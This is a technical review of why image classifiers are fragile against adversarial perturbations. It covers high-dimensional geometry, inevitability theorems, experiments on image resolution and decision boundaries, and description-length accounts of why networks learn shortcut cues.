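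The side-by-side experiments are less open to that criticism, because both pictures show the same thing and the controls keep the perturbation's overall statistics. They suggest that people can detect at least some of the patterns but give them very little weight. But the perturbations came from attacks on several networks at once, which favours perturbations that transfer between networks. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations would make a useful comparison. If they left people's choices at 50% while transferring perturbations of the same size moved them to 55%, the bias is very unlikely to be a reaction to altered pixels in general.

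## Whether high input dimension makes fragility unavoidable

The explanations so far trace fragility to what networks learn, or fail to learn, from natural data. But an image has thousands of input values, and an attacker can change all of them at once. If that alone made every accurate classifier fragile, fragility would reveal almost nothing about natural images.

### Many small changes to one sum

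Goodfellow and colleagues made the simplest case for this view in 2014 with a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ of the input values. Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every value with a positive weight and decreases every value with a negative one. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, the score rises by

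$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

If every input to a linear model changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual limit of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average absolute weight. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift for weights of equal size is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 1.7 times one weight. Matching the signs to the weights therefore makes the shift about 55 times as large, and this ratio grows as the square root of the input dimension.

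Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were close enough to linear for the same attack to work. Their *fast gradient sign method* computes how the loss responds to each input value, then moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, this step made a network misclassify 89.4% of test digits. Training the network on digits with random changes of the same size only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, while training it on changes computed by the fast gradient sign method reduced it to 17.9%.

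This explains why chosen changes do more damage than random ones, but not why they are large enough to flip the label. As Tanay and Griffin pointed out, the ordinary score is also a sum of $n$ terms, so whether the label flips depends on how far apart the classes are in each value. Suppose two classes differ by the same small amount in every value, and each value varies within its class with a standard deviation of 0.25, independently of the others. A classifier that adds up 100 such values needs the class averages to be 0.082 apart to reach 95% accuracy. If an attacker moves every value by 8/255, the classifier's accuracy falls to 65%. With 3,072 values, averages only 0.015 apart are enough for 95% accuracy, but under the same attack the classifier is right about once in twenty million times.

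High dimension thus lets a classifier be accurate by adding up clues that are each weaker than the attacker's step, but it does not force the clues to be that weak. Enlarging an image by copying its pixels doesn't change how much the classes differ at each pixel, which is why Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits were no easier to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can in principle keep its output constant around every training image. An argument that fragility is unavoidable has to cover every possible classifier.

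### Why most points lie near a boundary

Such arguments use *concentration of measure*, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a set contains at least half of the space, almost all the remaining points are close to it. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, 45% of the surface lies more than 0.1 away from a given hemisphere. In 3,072 dimensions, less than one part in seven million does, because a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 0.018, and a distance of 0.1 from the equator is more than five standard deviations.

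A hemisphere is also the extreme case. By the *isoperimetric inequality*, any other set with half of the surface has at least as many points within a given distance of it. A differently shaped boundary therefore can't make a classifier less fragile than a hemisphere does. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) notes more generally that if a classifier divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few regions of substantial size, most points have a neighbour in a different region.

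Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this to an artificial task. The data lies on two spheres with the same centre and different radii, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. They related the share $\mu$ of points that a model gets wrong to the average distance from a point to the nearest error. On a sphere of radius 1, that distance is at most roughly

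$$\frac{z_\mu}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where a standard normal variable exceeds $z_\mu$ with probability $\mu$. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error about 0.10 away on average. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases the distance to 0.21, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. Experiments fit this picture. As *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) recounts, in more than 60 dimensions a search could find points on the spheres that a model confidently misclassified, even when the model had made no errors on a huge validation set.

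In this task, though, the data fills every dimension of its sphere, and the errors lie on the sphere too, so Stutz and colleagues would call them ordinary generalization errors. Natural images vary in far fewer ways. With 20 dimensions instead of 500, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance of about 0.5 to the nearest error. So whether the argument applies to photographs depends on how they fill the space.

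### How thinly the data must be spread

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made this dependence explicit for images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, every possible image is a point in a cube with $n$ dimensions and volume 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest probability density that class $c$ reaches anywhere in the cube. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class $c$, then for a random image $x$ of that class,

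$$\Pr\big[x \text{ is misclassified or has another label within } \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; 1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an L2 size. This version includes a correction to the published formula by *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

In the proof, inputs with labels other than $c$ fill at least half of the cube, so by an isoperimetric inequality nearly all of the cube is within $\varepsilon$ of them. The remaining region, where class $c$ would be safe from attack, has a tiny volume. The density of class $c$ is never above $U_c$, so the share of its images in that region is at most $U_c$ times the region's volume.

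Suppose two classes split the cube evenly, each spread uniformly over its half, so that $U_c = 2$. Then at least 71% of images have another label within a distance of 0.5, and at least 98.6% have one within 1. These distances are short compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A companion theorem shows that an attacker can reach another label from 99.7% of such images by changing only 150 of the 3,072 values.

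The result is much weaker for attacks with an L∞ limit. At 8/255 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A tighter proof couldn't close the gap with L2 attacks. If a classifier's output depends only on whether one pixel is above 0.5, an L∞ attack of 8/255 changes the output for about 6% of uniformly distributed images, while an L2 attack of 0.5 can put all the change into that pixel and succeed on every image.

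Shafahi and colleagues also count any nearby input with a different label as an adversarial example, so their theorem applies even to a perfect classifier. If two classes together fill the cube, most images lie near the true boundary. An attacker who moves an image across that boundary changes its correct label, and a person's answer would change too, so this is not fragility in the usual sense. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the distance to inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but their version still assumes that the data itself has strong concentration of measure.

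That assumption is hard to meet. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image used only 90% of its range, and the class were spread evenly over the remaining space, $U_c$ would be about $10^{140}$. The formula would then guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 10, twenty times the usual limit. Real images are far more restricted, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. If they lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, $U_c$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold by adding slight noise to every pixel. This makes the density finite again, but noise of up to 8/255 around a single image still gives a density of nearly $10^{3{,}700}$.

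"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" does not claim that high input dimension alone makes fragility unavoidable. One of its theorems covers MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels. If no classifier can withstand changes of L2 size $\varepsilon$ on the original digits, none can withstand changes of size $b\varepsilon$ on the enlarged ones, and the converse also holds. Enlarging an image also multiplies its L2 norm by $b$, so the best achievable robustness relative to that norm is the same at every resolution. Ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Adversarially trained networks closely matched the theorem, withstanding changes about twice as large each time the image width doubled.

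Their comparison of two datasets is also evidence against dimension as the cause of fragility. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were still much more fragile, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied images, which they argue lower its density ceiling. That is plausible, but they did not measure the ceiling for either dataset, and photographs are also harder to classify than digits for other reasons.

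### When a robust classifier exists

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) conclude that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a very small part of the input space. They call such data "concentrated", but this report uses *localized* to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

Scale the inputs so that they all fit in a ball $B$ of radius 1. Let $A$ be the region that the classifier assigns to some class, and let $S$ be the part of $A$ that is at least $\varepsilon$ from every other label. Only images in $S$ are safe from attack. The *Brunn–Minkowski inequality*, a standard result about the volumes of combined shapes, gives

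$$\text{Vol}(A)^{1/n} \;\ge\; \text{Vol}(S)^{1/n} + \varepsilon\,\text{Vol}(B)^{1/n}$$

Since $A$ fits inside $B$, it follows that

$$\text{Vol}(S) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\text{Vol}(A) \;\le\; e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\text{Vol}(A)$$

If the classifier fails on at most a fraction $\delta$ of attacked images, then $S$ must contain at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the images in at least one class.

Any data that varies in only a few dozen ways easily meets this condition, though it sounds demanding. CIFAR-10 images fit in a ball of radius 27.7, and scaling that to radius 1 turns the usual L2 limit on perturbations from 0.5 into 0.018. The class then has to fit into about $10^{-24}$ of the volume that the classifier assigns to it, because in 3,072 dimensions, making a region 1.8% narrower in every direction shrinks its volume to about that fraction.

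Localization isn't enough, however, because several classes could occupy the same small region, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class $k$ needs a region $S_k$ that contains at least a share $1-\delta$ of its images, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its images may lie within $2\varepsilon$ of another class's region. Some classifier then fails on at most a share $\delta + \gamma$ of attacked images. It assigns every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$ to class $k$, except points that are also within $\varepsilon$ of another class's region. The separation condition uses $2\varepsilon$ because an attacker can move an image by $\varepsilon$ and the classifier expands the other class's region by another $\varepsilon$.

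One of their examples is on a sphere, where one class lies within 0.1 radians of a fixed point and the other is uniform over the rest. The first class is so dense that the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee of fragility, and a flat cut between the classes is robust. High dimension helps here. The same concentration of measure that makes evenly spread data fragile puts nearly every point of the uniform class close to 90 degrees from the fixed point in 3,072 dimensions, which leaves a wide, nearly empty gap between the classes. A cut about halfway across that gap would withstand changes of 0.6 radians to almost any point in either class.

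Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images are localized too, since human vision is a fairly robust classifier for them. The inference is reasonable, but it shows only that a robust classifier is possible. Their theorem does not provide a way to find one from a limited number of training images, and training may well produce a classifier that is not robust.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

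*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026) used the same pictures at several resolutions to separate the effect of dimension from that of subject matter. Its three datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and computer-generated pictures that networks had to match to one of ten image generators. The researchers shrank each picture to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks in total, using four network designs for each dataset and size and training each design in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with two kinds of image cleaning before classification.

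They also measured how localized each class is, using versions of the pictures only 32 to 96 pixels wide. For each class they found the smallest box, aligned with its principal components, that contained all its images. They then computed

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \text{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \text{Vol}(\text{box}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

For the seed pictures, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases, so the pictures vary very little in more directions.

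These measurements are rough. A box has no volume unless there are more images than dimensions, so the team kept the pictures small for this step. Even a picture 96 pixels wide has 27,648 values, and each seed class has only 300 photographs, so the team made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering. That still leaves barely more images than dimensions, so the smallest variances are underestimated. For normally distributed data, this would add about 0.4 to $\lambda$ at the largest size, much less than the observed rise of 2.1. The altered copies are a more serious concern, because the box partly reflects how the team made them.

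Even so, classes this localized are far outside the range where the inevitability theorem is useful. A class that fits in such a box must have a density of at least $e^{\lambda n}$ somewhere. If $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per value, so that $\varepsilon^2 = n\gamma$, the most favourable guarantee becomes

$$\Pr[\text{misclassified or attackable}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{e^{\,n(\lambda - \pi\gamma)}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}$$

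Substituting $\lambda = 2.91$, $n = 27{,}648$ and a typical $\gamma$ of 0.00001 gives a lower bound of 1 minus a number with almost 35,000 digits. Probabilities are never negative, so this bound guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only when $\gamma$ reaches about 0.93. For comparison, turning every pixel from black to white gives $\gamma = 1$.

Larger pictures were easier to attack, which should not have happened if high dimension harmed robustness only through this theorem. The table shows the average $\lambda$ and the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The typical change per value is the root mean square, in steps of 1/255.

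| Pictures | λ, 32 to 96 pixels wide | Change per value, 64 to 400 pixels wide | L2 size of the same change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 to 2.91 | 6.6 to 1.7 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food | 0.82 to 2.27 | 4.5 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 1.28 to 2.70 | 2.2 to 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The change per value fell in all three sets, although the total L2 change grew. Per-value change is the fairer measure across resolutions because it would stay constant if the larger pictures were simply enlargements of the smaller ones. By that measure, more pixels made these networks more fragile.

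Part of the drop may come from the adversarial training itself. During training, the attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a fixed L2 length, as is usual, the attack could change each value by about 4.6/255 at a width of 64 pixels but only 0.7/255 at 400. The networks would have had less protection per pixel at higher resolution. This can't be the whole explanation, since an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the food pictures showed the same trend, from 0.9/255 to 0.3/255.

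The team also studied attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. In theory, the extra distance these attacks need is small if every label covers a fixed share of the cube. With ten labels of equal volume, it is at most about 0.86 in L2, however many pixels there are. This theorem relies on the same density ceiling as before, so it gives no guarantee for real images. In the experiments, reaching a chosen label took roughly two to four times the mean squared change of an attack that accepted any wrong label. This ratio shrank at higher resolutions for seeds and food, but for the generated pictures it was slightly higher at the highest resolution than at the lowest.

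Natural images therefore seem to be localized enough to meet the necessary condition for robust classifiers to exist, yet trained networks get more fragile as pixels are added. The team leaves open whether the geometry, the data or the networks cause this. The theorems can't explain it on data like this, so the cause more likely lies in the networks or the way they use the data.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

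Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause in the regions that networks assign to each class. Their *perceptual manifold* for a class $c$ is the set of all inputs that a network confidently places in it:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

where $D$ is the input dimension and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the class. To sample this set, they start with an image of uniform random noise, change it step by step to increase the probability of the class, and stop when that exceeds 0.9. After each step they return any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. They repeat this from many random starts and estimate the dimension of the resulting images.

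For the WideResNet with zero robust accuracy, the participation ratio of the sampled images was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. Nearly all the samples looked like noise. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the ratio was above 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50's samples and about 20 for natural classes. With CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and no different for a string of random letters.

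Salvatore and colleagues propose that these huge sets cause fragility, because a set that fills nearly all of image space must pass close to every image. They work this out for a simple shape. Let the perceptual manifold be an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions and a random centre, and take a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance between them is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

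where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In each direction, the difference between two uniform random values has variance 1/6. The first term adds this up over the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Along the other $d$ directions, the point is about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid already covers $R$ of that.

With $d = 10$ and $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance is about 510, almost the same as between two random points. In the paper's simulation, it fell to about 50 for ellipsoids with the full 3,072 dimensions. That is still a distance of about 7, fourteen times the usual L2 limit. Distance therefore falls as the ellipsoid's dimension rises, but the simulation does not show that it falls far enough to make adversarial examples imperceptible.

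A prediction from this idea was also tested on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and random noise images had to be moved farther to reach them. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell to about 250 for the most robust networks. Starting from natural images instead of noise gave similar distances. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

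### Whether this explains fragility or restates it

The way the samples are made accounts for some of this correlation. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072 to begin with. A very fragile network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly the full ratio. A robust network requires much larger changes, and changes towards the same class tend to resemble one another, which is enough to lower the ratio. To that extent, a low ratio is a result of the network's robustness rather than an independent cause of it.

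The word "dimension" is also misleading here. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if an image scores above 0.9, every image close enough to it does too. The set of images scoring above 0.9 therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The same is true of the images a person would call a cat, since a cat photograph with faint noise still looks like a cat. The figure of 10 for natural cat photographs describes only what cameras tend to produce. Comparing it with a network's 3,060 exaggerates the gap between networks and people, who also accept noisy photographs, sketches and paintings. The gap is surely real, because nobody sees a cat in the noise images, but these numbers don't measure its size.

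The fixed threshold of 0.9 also makes networks harder to compare. Ordinary networks often give 95% or more to the correct class of a CIFAR-10 test image, while robust ones give only 60% to 70%. A robust network therefore rarely reaches 0.9, and many real cat photographs fall outside its "cat" set. Because the threshold is in effect stricter for robust networks, it probably lowers their measured dimension and lengthens the path from noise. The 0.8 threshold used on ImageNet has the same problem.

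Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 2 before they become probabilities leaves every label the same, so robust accuracy cannot change, but it makes the network more confident and so enlarges its perceptual manifold. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at its typical confidence on correctly labelled test images, or show that the ranking of the 18 networks stays the same across a range of thresholds. The mismatch between the threshold and typical scores is larger for CLIP. Images had to reach a matching score of 0.6, but real photographs of a cat score only about 0.3 against a plain description, so the sampled set excludes typical photographs of the thing described.

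Some sampling choices could also matter. Salvatore and colleagues sometimes had to add noise or momentum to reach the threshold, mostly for the more robust networks, and in each of two networks they failed to reach it for one class. Added noise would tend to raise the ratio, so it probably doesn't explain why robust networks had lower ratios.

Salvatore and colleagues still showed that ordinary networks give confident labels to vast numbers of meaningless images, and that adversarial training reduces this although nobody designed it to. To show that the size of the regions these images occupy causes fragility, researchers would have to shrink those regions directly, for instance by training networks to give low confidence to noise-like images, and see whether robust accuracy near natural images rises. It might not, because a network could learn to reject noise far from any photograph and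 still have a decision boundary very close to each one.

### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) directly measured how far natural images lie from a network's decision boundaries. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that alters the network's label, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, then for one perpendicular to both, and so on. The distances are upper bounds because each search might miss a smaller change.

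They did this for 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, stopping at 50 directions per image, and every image reached 50. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and for the ordinary network the changes to the image were still hard to see at the fiftieth. The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when the attacker can use only the first direction or only the tenth. Without an attack, accuracy is 95.3% for the ordinary network and 90.8% for the adversarially trained one.

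| L2 size of change | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Moving an image by 0.5, the usual limit, along any of the first ten directions is enough to fool the ordinary network on every image tested. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther away in all ten directions, and by more in the later ones. Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of these directions. The boundary was usually only a little farther away along the combinations, so the vulnerable directions are not isolated. A WideResNet, a larger network of a related design, gave about the same distances after ordinary training and somewhat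 larger ones after adversarial training.

Finding 50 perpendicular directions is hard to reconcile with a purely linear account. A linear classifier with ten classes compares the correct class with nine others, so at most nine perpendicular directions can matter. A change perpendicular to all nine, however large, doesn't affect any comparison. The boundary must therefore bend around the image, and measurements of its curvature confirm that it does, especially in ordinary networks.

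Fifty directions are still few enough to explain why random noise is mostly harmless. They make up 1.6% of the 3,072 input dimensions, and a random change has only about 13% of its length within them. The search stopped at 50, so there may be many more.

Results differed on MNIST's handwritten digits, where the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of test images. A change of size 2 along the first direction reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 1.8%, but the same change along the tenth left accuracy at 93.6%. MNIST images have fewer input values than CIFAR-10 images, and most of their pixels are close to pure black or white, so an attacker can push them only one way. Repeating the search on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have about as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, would show how much of the difference is due to dimension.

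## How compressible regularities both help and limit prediction

A photograph of a dog contains many patterns that could identify its label, including the outline, the fur, the grass in the background and faint patterns that people overlook. A network can often label its training images correctly using only some of these patterns. The compressible-regularities account is meant to predict which ones the network will learn, based on how many bits each pattern takes to describe and how many it saves.

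### Description length

*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and a code that exploits this imbalance needs only about 7,200 bits. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description.

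For labelled images, we can take the images as given and describe only the labels. The *description length* of the labels $D$ under a rule $H$ is

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

A set of labels can be described by stating a rule and then correcting its predictions. If the rule gives the true label a probability $p$, the correction takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 6.6 bits at 1%. The *minimum description length* principle is to choose the rule that minimizes the total number of bits for the rule and its corrections. A rule that lists every label needs no corrections, but it is as long as the labels themselves.

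The result depends on the language used to state the rule. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, but on a small dataset that amount can decide which rule gives the shortest description. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use upper bounds or simpler codes. Computing time also matters, because a learner with little time may find no pattern in the digits of π, even though a short program prints them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore measures the structure in data by the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest description within a limit on computation.

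### Why short rules predict new data

There are few short rules, so a bad one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a standard version of this argument. Suppose that some rule of $k$ bits gets every label right, and that the learner picks the shortest rule that fits all $n$ training examples. A rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. At most $2^k$ rules are no longer than $k$ bits, so the chance that any such bad rule fits is at most $2^k e^{-\varepsilon n}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned rule therefore satisfies

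$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With a 1,000-bit rule, 50,000 examples and $\delta$ of 1%, the error is at most 1.4%. If the shortest correct rule takes 100,000 bits, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A learner with a million times as many equally long rules to choose from needs only about 20 more bits to specify one, which raises the bound only slightly.

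The proof only covers new examples from the training distribution. Two rules can fit the same training data and have the same guarantee, yet disagree on inputs from outside that distribution, including perturbed images. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a language model that reads all of its own written working may learn to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. Copying is a shorter rule than solving the problem, but it fails when the two values differ.

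Grünwald calls preferring short rules a strategy for small samples. It doesn't require believing that the world is simple, and the rule it selects can become more complex as data accumulates.

The bound applies to an ideal learner, and real networks do not search through rules in order of length. Their *simplicity bias*, the tendency to end up with functions that have short descriptions, is something researchers have to measure indirectly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, blend one input gradually into another and fit the network's output along the way with a sum of standard polynomials $T_k$, each with a coefficient $c_k$. Their measure is the *effective degree*:

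$$\text{ED} = \sum_k k\,|c_k|$$

A network's effective degree is low if its output changes steadily along lines between real inputs and high if it oscillates. For an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 different training settings, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. This correlation is somewhat inflated because it is for the best-performing variant of the measure. Stronger evidence is that penalizing effective degree during training improved generalization on both images and text. But lines between real inputs include few of the directions that an attacker would choose, so a low effective degree is only weak evidence of robustness.

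### The no-free-lunch objection

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that short rules have no advantage in prediction if every way of labelling the inputs with two classes is equally likely. The training labels then carry no information about the other labels, so every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples, whether it favours simple rules or complicated ones.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that natural data is nothing like a random draw from all possible labellings. Nearly all possible labellings look like coin tosses. The chance that random bits can be shortened by $k$ bits is at most $2^{1-k}$, so the chance of shortening them by 100 bits is less than one in $10^{29}$. Listing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images directly takes about 166,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues got well below that by compressing a trained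 image network, even after counting the network, the program that runs it and the bits needed to correct its predictions.

Networks also seem to favour simple functions on data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tabular data, such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained image networks on them. The networks predicted well, and an error bound based on their compressed size came close to their actual test error. Even language models with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones, so part of the bias towards simplicity exists before training.

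This answers the objection but doesn't show which structure a network uses. A grassy background and the shape of a cow can both shorten the description of the label "cow". Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems on which a learner generalizes poorly and adversarial inputs on which a good model fails.

### When a longer rule pays for itself

Marty and colleagues use description length to predict which structure a network will use. For $N$ training examples, they write the expected cost of a model $p$, leaving out the randomness that no model can remove, as

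$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\big]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is the average number of extra bits per label from using the model's probabilities $p_x$ in place of the true ones $p^*_x$. The first term is fixed and the second grows in proportion to $N$, so each model's total is a linear function of $N$. With few examples, the model that takes the fewest bits to state has the smallest total. As $N$ grows, models that take more bits to state but predict better come to have smaller totals.

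They compare three models for data that comes from several *environments*, such as birds photographed in different places:

- The *shortcut* model uses a simple cue that is often right, such as water in the background of a water bird.
- The *robust* model uses only cues that hold in every environment, such as the bird's own features. "Robust" here means reliable in new places, and has nothing to do with small perturbations.
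- The *all-cues* model also works out from the image $x$ which environment $e$ it comes from, and then uses whatever predicts the label $y$ there.

The all-cues model predicts with

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x)$$

No model does better on the training distribution, but it can fail in an environment it has never met.

An invented example shows how the choice depends on $N$. Suppose that the three rules have these costs in bits:

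| Rule | To state it | Extra per example | Total at 1,000 examples | Total at 20,000 | Total at 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1,100 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| All cues | 10,000 | 0.02 | 10,020 | 10,400 | 14,000 |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.20 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description beyond 4,500 examples. The all-cues rule takes another 9,000 bits and saves a further 0.08 bits per example, so it gives the shortest description beyond 112,500. The robust rule is the shortest option only between those two sizes. More data therefore helps at first, when the robust rule replaces the shortcut, and later does harm, when learning the peculiarities of each environment shortens the total description.

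The range also depends on the cues. If the shortcut were less reliable and needed 0.40 bits per example, the first switch would come at 3,000 examples. If the all-cues rule took 20,000 bits to state, the second would come at 237,500. If the all-cues rule took less than 1,360 bits, the robust rule would not need the fewest total bits at any dataset size.

### Coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured each digit red or green, and the colour that went with each answer depended on which of two environments the image came from. In some experiments they also replaced the last column of pixels with a black and white watermark drawn from a separate set for each environment.

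In one experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment and none had a watermark. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape was always right. In another experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour was useless on its own. The digit's shape was right 85% of the time, because the researchers had flipped some labels. A network could do better than that by memorizing 100 watermarks, using them to identify the environment, and then reading the answer from the colour.

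The team estimated the cost of stating each rule from how fast a network learns it. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one kind of cue was informative, and measured how many bits each new label cost. If $p_i$ is the network trained on the first $i-1$ examples and $p_N$ is the final one, the estimate is

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) \big]$$

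A rule counts as simple if a network learns it from a few examples. The team retrained only at selected dataset sizes because retraining for every example would have taken far too long.

They then trained new networks on the full images and shuffled one cue at a time across the test images. The network relied most on the cue whose shuffling reduced accuracy most. Networks switched from colour to shape in the first experiment and from shape to watermarks in the second, at about the predicted dataset sizes. Across many variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 and were nearly equal. Noisier colours made networks switch to shape at smaller dataset sizes, and larger sets of watermarks made them keep using shape up to larger dataset sizes.

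The argument is somewhat circular, because the team used networks to measure the simplicity that is supposed to explain what networks learn. But the prediction could have failed, since the speed at which networks learn each cue in isolation need not determine which one they use when the cues compete. The theory was less accurate about the switch between cues, which it predicts will be sudden. Real networks moved gradually from one cue to the other and used both for a while. The theory also assumes that the cues are separate, which the patterns in a photograph rarely are. The tests used only networks with two hidden layers.

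### Simplicity bias as a cause of fragility

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had made the stronger claim that simplicity bias could explain adversarial fragility as well as good generalization. They measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If one class has low values and the other has high ones, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

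In one experiment, networks received inputs of 50 values, one simple and 49 five-band, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. The networks used only the simple value. Shuffling the other 49 across examples had no effect, although the same networks learned the five-band values perfectly when the simple one was absent. Four network designs were also tested on pictures that stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck. All four relied entirely on the digit, even though one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

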